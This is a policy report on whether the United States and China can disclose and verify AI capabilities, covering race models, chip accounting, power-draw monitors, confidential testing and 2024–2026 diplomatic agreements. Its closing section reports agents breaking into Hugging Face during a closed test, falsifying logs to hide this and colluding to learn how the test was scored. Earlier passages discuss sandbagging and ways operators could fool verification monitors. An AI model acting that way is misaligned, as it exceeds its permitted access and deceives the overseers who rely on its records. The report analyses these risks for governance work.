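AI developers publish a great deal, and Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. Firms also advertise what their models can do, whereas governments had no commercial reason to publicize the yields of their warheads. Two governments could therefore already know a fair amount about each other's public systems and focus the exchange on unreleased ones.

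Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also let experts from rival countries try out a test or a monitoring method on the same model without either side revealing a secret. Nuclear scientists had no real warhead that both sides could take apart, so in 2016 they tested their zero-knowledge method on metal cubes. But an open-weight release also gives away the capability, and the developer can't undo it.

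The hardware is also fairly easy to find for now. Barnett reports that large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, and that a few factories make almost all of the best ones. A state would therefore reveal little by declaring where its largest data centres are. The rival would learn where the work happens but not what it has achieved, as with the Indian and Pakistani lists of nuclear sites.

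### Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

Accurate disclosure could still do harm if it made both sides hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between them.

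Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the laggard has to cut its own to just under s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e.

The leader won't choose a safety level above Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity between the rivals. Between bitter enemies (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 limits the safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

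If each team knows only its own ability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e). With e = 1, a leader with an ability of 1.5 chooses 0.75 and accepts a 25% chance of disaster. If it then learned that its rival's ability was 1.2, it would have to cut its safety level to 0.3. If it instead learned that its rival's ability was only 0.2, it could take every precaution and reduce the risk to zero.

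Disclosure therefore makes close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these average chances of disaster for two teams. The range of ability is how much the teams can differ in ability, relative to the most that a team can gain by dropping all precautions.

| Enmity | Range of ability | Neither knows any abilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
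|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When teams compete to build advanced AI, knowing more about each other's abilities usually raises the risk. But it can be safer for two teams to know both their abilities than for each to know only its own, if they are less hostile and cutting corners matters a lot relative to ability. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information in that case, and keeping private knowledge secure when ability matters more or the teams are more hostile. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

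In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and 73% when m is 10. In their main example, public knowledge of both sides' abilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. If luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners against a close rival, so the main effect of disclosure is to reveal the races that aren't worth running.

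Emery-Xu and colleagues support this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and American planners, who thought they were far behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 4. Credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. By contrast, the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik started a race in space because it showed Washington that the United States was close behind. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without provoking a race.

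These cases fit the model only loosely. The missile race was mostly about numbers rather than neglected safety, and South Africa had no close competitor in building the bomb. Still, the cases show that both disclosure and secrecy can have the effects the model predicts.

It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a state to see a race as more decisive when it expects fast, predictable progress, and Barnett sees no clear sign that AI progress is slowing. But methods spread quickly, and nobody knows whether a lead of a few months would be decisive. The model treats each state's ability as fixed, but a leader that discloses a training method along with its progress helps its rival catch up, and shared knowledge is most dangerous when the race is close.

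It may also be too optimistic to expect a state that is far behind to relax. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which unsafe choices brought faster progress but built up a private risk of at most 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The results did not support the main prediction, that the size of this risk would affect behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, though governments may behave differently from volunteers in a game.

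### Disclosing capabilities to prevent a panic

The best argument for disclosing capabilities is that a rival with no information may assume the worst and attack before it is too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that rivals describe the purpose and capabilities of each of their systems, so that neither mistakes rapid progress for preparations to attack. Barnett recommends exchanging the locations of major data centres and updates on what developers' internal systems can do. He thinks this would help prepare for later inspections and help each government see when the other was approaching a dangerous level of capability.

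An example with invented numbers shows when disclosure could prevent a war. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the other side used AI to dominate it, but only 30 if it prevented this by attacking the other side's data centres. It will attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30%. If it wrongly puts that chance at 40% and an honest report lowers its estimate to 20%, the report prevents a war. But if the danger is greater than the rival thought, an honest report could raise its estimate above 30% and start a war.

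A leading state whose disclosures would alarm its rival can still try to show that it won't abuse its position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might reassure adversaries who expect it to gain a decisive advantage from AI. Suppose the rival sees an 80% chance that the leading state will gain such an advantage and a 50% chance that it would then use it. The rival then faces, by its own estimate, a 40% chance that the advantage will be gained and used. If the leading state can lower the 50% to 25%, that overall chance falls to 20%, even though its lead is no smaller. But a promise of restraint may not bind a later government, as Gorbachev saw when Reagan offered to share missile defences.

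### Sharing only safety methods

Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious. They ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, help one rival catch up, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. By these tests, they find that rivals can more easily work together on methods of verifying claims about AI and on shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Protocols mostly contain what both sides already know. Both sides also have more reason to trust a verification method they developed together, although one of them might hide a flaw in it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest reducing that risk by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws.

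They consider joint evaluations and shared infrastructure harder. A test for dangerous abilities can show a developer how close it is to building them, and a shared computing centre could also train military systems. But they don't rule these areas out, since countries could, for example, jointly test whether models produce biased answers without revealing much about their security.

This position has the best precedent. Bucknall and colleagues cite the American warhead locks of the 1960s, although they say the United States shared basic designs, which is more than McNaughton's public speech revealed. The locks made bombs safer without making them more powerful, but some AI safety methods also improve a model's performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. Governments would therefore have to judge each method separately.

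Sharing safety methods also doesn't reveal how far ahead a rival is, so it does little to prevent a panic. *The IAEA Solution* proposes a larger bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. This gives the laggard a reason to hold back, but the leader would have to choose discoveries that wouldn't help the laggard develop that technology.

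### Keeping the lead secret

In both race models, keeping progress private is the better choice if the race is decisive and the rivals are hostile. A leader whose rival doesn't know how close it is may have time to be careful. Secrecy also protects short, valuable methods that a rival could use at once, and it lets a state disclose later, whereas a disclosure can't be taken back.

The argument holds only if the leader can keep its secrets. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think it implausible that a developer could keep its research ideas and weights safe from a determined superpower. If they are right, the leader would lose its secrets without getting anything in return, as the Americans did with the atomic bomb. They also doubt that a rival would tolerate a government project to win a monopoly on powerful AI. Such a project would need huge data centres,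 which satellites could see, and the rival might sabotage it.

Secrecy can also make the project harder to control at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that secrecy hinders proper public debate about the dangers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. A leading state that hides its progress but visibly builds data centres may therefore provoke the competition it hoped to avoid, while its rival has to guess how urgent the race is.

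### Letting each side spy on the other

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, who directs an AI safety centre, and two technology executives, proposes relying mainly on espionage. They expect states to watch each other's AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that might give one state control over the rest. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Its great advantage is that neither side has to trust the other or agree to disclose anything. In the 1960s, satellites similarly let rivals monitor each other's missile silos without trust or prior agreement, and formal agreements followed. Hendrycks and his co-authors would add inspections later to make the arrangement more stable.

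The main objection is that AI progress is much harder to observe than a missile silo. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal depends on reliable observation but underestimates its difficulty. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the model inside it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that if a developer needed only a little extra training to make an existing model dangerous, rivals might get no warning. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI objects that the red lines are unclear as well as hard to monitor.

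Poor observation could also lead to attacks on harmless projects. Suppose 5% of a rival's large projects are dangerous, and that spies raise the alarm for 90% of those and for 10% of the rest. Only about a third of the alarms would then be correct, so a government that sabotaged a project after every alarm would hit about two harmless projects for each dangerous one.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's project endangered their survival, so it is better to make those threats more stable. This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks governments would let a rival win. Such threats also give states a reason to disclose more, since a state would want to correct a false alarm that its rival was ready to act on.

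Relying on espionage also makes the right level of security hard to set. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that projects would have to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but open enough for rival states to follow their progress. A spy who gets far enough into an AI laboratory to judge its progress can probably steal its methods, and perhaps the weights, whereas a photograph of a missile silo revealed nothing about how to build the missile.

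## How a rival could check a state's claims about its AI

A government needs a rival's help to find out reliably what the rival's AI chips are calculating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides the task into parts: checking that the AI work a state reports happened as reported and followed the rules, that its known data centres did nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones. A state could cheat by evading any one of these checks, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest check.

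### "We trained nothing larger than X"

Suppose a state promises not to train any AI system with more than 10²⁶ operations, the level above which an American order temporarily required developers to report. Suppose also that each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. A run of that size needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

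or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could finish it in 100 days with some 29,000 chips, or in a year with 7,900. If inspectors know what all but a few thousand of the state's chips have been doing, they can conclude that it hasn't made such a run. Researchers call this compute accounting.

Checking a state's claims would start with an inventory of its AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory to the data centre. Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips untraced, more than thirty times as many as the example needs.

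Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check what the known chips had done. During training, each chip holds part of the system's weights. At random moments, on average every ten days, built-in software would copy those weights for the owner to store. The software would also compute a short code from them, which would serve as a commitment like those proposed for weapons lists. The owner would also keep a record of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, examine them for tampering and read the codes. For each code, the owner would have to produce the record of the training run it came from.

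A false training record should be hard to invent, because a chip's share of the weights contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on the exact data and settings. Re-running the whole record would take as much computing as the original training, so inspectors would re-run only a sample of short stretches and check whether the results were close to the recorded weights. They can't demand an exact match, because the same steps may give slightly different results each time. Detecting data and code designed to fool these partial checks is still an open problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

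Inspectors need to check more chips to catch smaller violations. Suppose the limit on a run is 10²⁵ operations, and an owner of 100,000 H100s exceeds it by another 10²⁵, which takes 314 of the chips a year at full speed. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 0.3% chance of holding a record from after the run passed the limit, so inspectors have to check about 770 chips over the year for a 90% chance of finding such a record. The number of inspections rises quickly as the limit falls, according to Shavit's figures for other cases.

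| Limit on a training run | Chips to inspect each year if the owner has 100,000 | If the owner has 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ operations (GPT-3, from 2020) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 10²⁵ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures apply only to runs at least twice the limit. They also assume that every chip has the logging software, which many older chips can't run securely. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit saw no straightforward way to distinguish it from AI training. Until someone found a way, inspectors would have to exempt some of the chips.

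### Measuring the work from outside

A sensor on the power supply doesn't depend on the chip's own records. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much secret computation a power meter could miss if the operator was trying to hide it. Chips can do very different amounts of work with the same amount of electricity, depending on how they run. Using measurements from Nvidia's A100 chips, they found that in the worst case a meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may be of a faster kind than the declared work. With all the extra checks they considered, including re-running the declared work under the same conditions, the figure fell to 5.9%.

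At full speed, the 29,000 chips in the example could do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If the same percentages applied to them, a meter alone could miss an entire forbidden run. With all the extra checks, it could miss at most about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. That is well under the limit of 10²⁶, though the missed operations could add up to the limit over nearly two years. Power meters therefore seem worth having mainly where inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

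In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson used a sensor to detect what kind of work a chip was doing, rather than how much. A clamp on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson trained a statistical model only on permitted work, which here meant answering queries and standing idle, and the model raised an alarm at anything else. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary queries, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

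The operator can easily spoil the method at the start by secretly training a system while inspectors record the permitted work. The monitor can then learn to accept training. In one test, training made up only about 5% of part of the recording, yet the monitor then missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a fault. Kimpson compares this to the problem of finding a genuine reference warhead. The suggested remedy is for inspectors to witness the recording, spread it over several days, and regularly test the monitor with training they know about.

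The trial used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the disguises weren't adapted to beat the detector. Kimpson also describes two other trials from 2026, in which programs learned from examples to recognise training. On unfamiliar families of models, Gargiulo and Kulp's program was right 97% of the time and Rahman and Tajdari's 98%. Against some new disguises, detection rates fell as low as 48% for Gargiulo and Kulp's program and 43% for Rahman and Tajdari's, although a second test brought Gargiulo and Kulp's rate back to at least 98%.

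### Hidden chips and better methods

None of this helps with chips the inspectors don't know about. The 29,000 chips in the example would draw about 29 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts can find most sites above 10 megawatts in satellite images, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program for spotting data centres found every site above that size and missed every smaller one. But they don't think anyone can rule out a deliberately concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

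A developer could also divide the chips among ten sites of 2,900 each. Each site would draw about 3 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably. Training across several sites is less efficient, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to plan for that disadvantage becoming small.

More efficient training methods have much the same effect. At the slowest rate that Barnett cites, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match the original system with about 3,200 chips in 100 days. The state could then build a system as capable as the one the limit was meant to prevent and still truthfully say that it had trained nothing above 10²⁶ operations, and inspectors could confirm that claim.

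Lowering the limit on the size of training runs makes violations harder to find. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, a threshold that only about 290 chips could reach in 100 days. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container, with cooling units like those on ordinary commercial buildings.

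Koopmanschap and Barten reply that if inspectors track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. The hidden stock can't grow after that, and it will gradually become outdated. Whistleblowers could reveal some of it. Cloud companies could also report suspicious customers, much as banks report payments, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that an organisation running its own chips has no cloud company to report it. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit will hold forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems for long enough to prepare defences against them.

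### "Our system can or cannot do Y"

To find out whether a rival's system can help someone design a virus, inspectors have to test it with questions. The owner won't hand over the weights, and the inspectors won't want to reveal their questions, since a developer who has seen them can train the system to pass.

Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which could let both sides keep their secrets. The owner loads the weights in encrypted form, and the inspectors load the questions. The hardware unlocks this material only for a testing program that both sides have read beforehand. Only the agreed result leaves the machine, with a digital signature showing that it came from that program. Harack and colleagues propose that the states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre for this work.

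In a reciprocal exchange, each side would naturally supply the questions used to test the other's system. Harack and colleagues advise states to develop their own tests and keep at least part of them secret. The system's owner then has to worry about what information the secret questions might extract. Baker and colleagues answer that a pass-or-fail result carries very little information. A thousand yes-or-no answers amount to only 1,000 bits, whereas a terabyte of weights contains 8 trillion.

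Even if the test protects the system's weights, one well-chosen question could reveal whether the system has information about a particular flaw in the inspectors' own military software. The owner would probably insist that the test report only a single overall result and that a program restrict what the inspectors can ask. The owner could also ask to see more of the questions, but that would make it easier to cheat on the test.

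The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with the American developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that makes privacy software. The pilot is encouraging, but its participants had much less reason to attack one another's equipment than rival states would. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break into current confidential computing systems.

Sealed hardware can also support a claim that a system is powerful. In an ordinary demonstration, human experts could be supplying the answers from another room, but they can't if the machine has no outside connection. A low score proves less than a high one, because the inspectors may have failed to draw out the system's full abilities, or the owner may have trained it to hide them, which researchers call sandbagging.

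Suppose inspectors think a system is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability. Their test detects the ability 60% of the time when it is present and wrongly reports it 1% of the time when it is absent. A positive result raises the probability that the system has the ability from 50% to 98%, but a negative result lowers it only to 29%. If the owner has trained the system to underperform, so that the test detects the ability only 10% of the time, a negative result lowers the probability only from 50% to 48%.

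If the owner let inspectors train the system a little further inside the sealed machine, which Shavit includes among the possible tests, they might uncover an ability that the owner had suppressed. Inspectors could also check whether the training data included biological sequences or code for cyberattacks. A system trained without such material is less likely to be dangerous, though it may have acquired some of the knowledge indirectly.

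### "This is the system we deploy"

A test is of little use if the state tests one system and deploys another. The sealed machine could compute a commitment, which is a code derived from the weights it tested. Inspectors could later compute a code in the same way from the weights on a randomly chosen chip in service. If the two codes matched, the weights would be identical. Changing a single weight would change the code, so every routine update would need a new commitment and perhaps a new test. The commitment would also have to cover the model's harness, the software that surrounds it.

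Identical weights don't prove that the system's answers came from them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on the cables in and out of a data centre and compute codes for everything that passed, while the owner kept the traffic itself. Inspectors could then choose records at random, and a neutral data centre could put the same queries to the committed system. A different answer would suggest that another system had produced the original one. But AI systems don't always answer the same query in exactly the same way, so inspectors would have to allow some variation, which a cheat could exploit.

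If inspectors checked 3,200 records at random, they would have a 96% chance of catching a state that had falsified one record in 1,000, but only a 27% chance if it had falsified one in 10,000. In a service that answered a billion queries a day, one in 10,000 would be 100,000 queries a day for a secret purpose. Random checks are therefore much better at showing what a data centre mainly does than at ruling out a small military use.

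These checks also cover only the data centres that inspectors can monitor. A state could run a different system elsewhere, or a copy of the approved one with its safeguards removed, on far fewer chips than training required.

### Equipment that neither side trusts

Chinese and American inspectors each have reason to doubt records kept by the other country's chips. Neither side can fully examine a finished modern chip, a problem that also affects information barriers for warheads. Harack and colleagues therefore see fewer obstacles to using separate devices for new checks, built with older, simpler chips that the two sides could inspect or even make together.

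Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid using any processor that both sides must trust. In their design, an optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the owner can confirm that only the codes are leaving. The two sides also generate the device's random numbers jointly, which stops either from hiding messages in them. The device could stop the results of a secret calculation from leaving by cable, but it couldn't prevent the calculation itself, so guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried the results out on a disk. The design was only a specification when it appeared in June 2026.

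Sensors can also reveal too much. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out the structure of AI models from a chip's magnetic emissions. A device installed to count calculations might therefore pick up technical secrets, just as the CORRTEX cable could pick up signals from a bomb. An information barrier could hide everything except the alarm, but both sides would have to trust it.

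A neutral data centre would be a tempting target for spies because it would hold both rivals' most advanced systems during tests. Harack and colleagues call for more research on whether confidential computing could withstand extremely sophisticated attacks. The two sides might have to destroy the disks and memory after each test, with inspectors from both watching, to make sure that no copy of a model survived.

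### What is ready, and what it would cost

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on equipment: security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence work. The rough estimates below draw on their work and that of Harack and colleagues.

| Method | How soon | Main weakness |
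|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Now, with little preparation | It depends on how many people know of a violation and how well they keep quiet |
| Confidential computing already built into some AI chips | Soon, where the chips have it | A capable state could probably break it |
| Separate network taps and sensors | Perhaps several months to build, but longer to test and install widely | Technical problems remain, and the analysis may need its own trusted computers |
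| New security features in AI chips | Several years | Chip-makers have to cooperate, and owners may have to replace older chips |

In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Baker and colleagues were slightly more cautious. They found plausible answers to every difficulty they identified, but expected that cheats could get round the technical layers of verification until research had made substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concluded that no single method is enough, but that several together could be effective. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argued that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors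 had managed.

These forecasts depend on governments starting the work. The trials so far suggest that individual parts of a verification system could work, but the conditions were much easier than they would be in a hostile state's data centres.

Cost estimates also cover only parts of the job. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with comparatively cheap components. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could catch a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among ten million chips that were each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021. Staff would probably be a small part of the total cost, since states might also have to replace insecure chips, store vast amounts of traffic and build the neutral data centre.

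### Claims that nobody can check yet

A state can't currently prove that its system lacks an ability, that it has no hidden cluster of a few thousand chips, or that it has deleted every copy of a model. It also can't prove that it has disclosed its best training method. Inspectors could run the disclosed method and confirm that it works, but the state might have a better one. If that method is short enough to remember, it might not appear in any record the inspectors can demand.

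Promises about military use of AI are among the hardest to check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left to future work the question of how to detect AI where an agreement forbids it, such as in nuclear weapons systems. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a very limited degree today, and still only to a limited degree after five years of serious effort. The weapons move, and an inspector who examined their software closely enough to check compliance could also learn how to defeat the weapons.

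## What the United States and China have agreed to tell each other about AI

The United States and China have begun to make promises about military AI, though such promises are hard to check. They have also agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of dangerous incidents. By early December 2026 neither government had publicly promised to tell the other what its AI systems can do.

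### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous November. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They announced no way to verify that either country was doing so. Inspectors would have had to examine nuclear command systems, which are among the most secret things either country has.

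President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. They assigned it to the officials already negotiating tariffs. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry later counted this round as the dialogue's first session. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the trade teams offer a fairly stable channel because they meet often, but they will probably steer the dialogue towards trade issues such as export controls.

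Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments published accounts of the results on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | They agreed "on the establishment of" an AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, but "related to AI" |
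| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, but "for AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use it, while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference is mostly about a label, although it could cause trouble later if one side argued that an ordinary AI program was outside the agreement. A larger problem is that both texts leave unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

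### Shenzhen and the American account of it

In a New York speech that EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) dates to 10 November, Bessent discussed the planned channel and a further subject, the testing of advanced models. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

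Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in two ways, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026): humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and no "major military operation" should start without a human.

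The first version would cover a small drone choosing a target. A general could comply with the second version by approving a whole campaign and letting machines decide every strike in it. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, raises the question of which version was meant and points out that either version goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

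In the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control (Global Times, 2026). The account does not mention military operations. Xi may well have agreed in private to what Bessent described, but so far the public evidence for that comes from the American side. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

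The status of the incident channel is also unclear. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement "in principle to explore" a way for the two countries to notify each other, which is weaker than the September promise to establish one. Neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had treated the promised exchange as the leaders' own meeting. If that reading is correct, the exchange took place on time.

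Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said in a television interview that Xi would attend, according to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) in the Russian newspaper AiF. On 4 December he told reporters only that China would be represented in some way, according to *Τραμπ* (2026) on the Greek site myportal.gr. The main unresolved issue there is tariffs.

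### What these commitments would reveal

None of the commitments made so far requires either government to reveal a capability's existence, quantity or performance, or the know-how behind it.

| Commitment | What a government would tell its rival | Disclosure of a capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Its opinions | No |
| Incident channel | That something has gone wrong | Not in itself, but details could reveal performance |
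| Exchange of testing practices | How it checks models before release | Not unless it adds scores (performance) or ways to draw out a model's abilities (know-how) |
| Human control of military decisions | How it intends to behave | No |

American officials could disclose that they test each new model for its ability to help someone make a virus, and say who runs the tests. Chinese officials could then adopt the same practice without learning how any American model had performed. If the Americans also reported an unreleased model's score, they would reveal that the model existed and how well it worked. Reporting the number of chips used to train it would also reveal how much hardware they had devoted to it.

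The closest precedent is the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents. Each promised to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, but neither had to say how many weapons it had or how they worked. As with sharing safety methods, the sender gives up little by issuing such notices, but they don't correct a rival's false estimate of how far ahead the sender is.

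### What a notification would need

A government can report only the incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both countries would first have to make their main AI companies report serious incidents to the authorities.

Six American companies that signed an AI accord with the White House met officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed that by the end of the year they would form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models. They also agreed to announce controls to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". A company with such controls is more likely to notice an incident, but the published milestones don't require it to tell the government about one.

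The two governments would then need a threshold for reporting incidents. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks online by itself) getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger could produce many notices, most of them about trivial break-ins, and officials might stop reading them carefully. Reporting only serious harm would produce fewer notices, but an agent could spend weeks inside a power company's network before it did enough harm to be reported.

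Somebody also has to receive the message and understand it. Triolo thinks this would need technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders. Neither government has publicly named an office for the channel. He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue, but a finance minister isn't an obvious person to contact urgently about a cyberattack. Even a well-staffed line can go unanswered in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

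Finally, the sender has to know what will happen to the information. A useful warning might describe the flaw an agent exploited, and the receiver could use the same flaw elsewhere. The receiver could also publish the warning to embarrass the sender or cite it to justify sanctions. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The START treaty is a partial model. It barred each side from publishing the other's missile data, but a similar rule would not stop a government from secretly using a software flaw.

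### When an accident looks like an attack

An attack in July 2026 shows how hard such a warning might be to give. During what was supposed to be a closed test, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American site where developers share AI systems. VOA, citing Reuters, says there were nearly 700 agents and that they falsified logs to hide what they had done.

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

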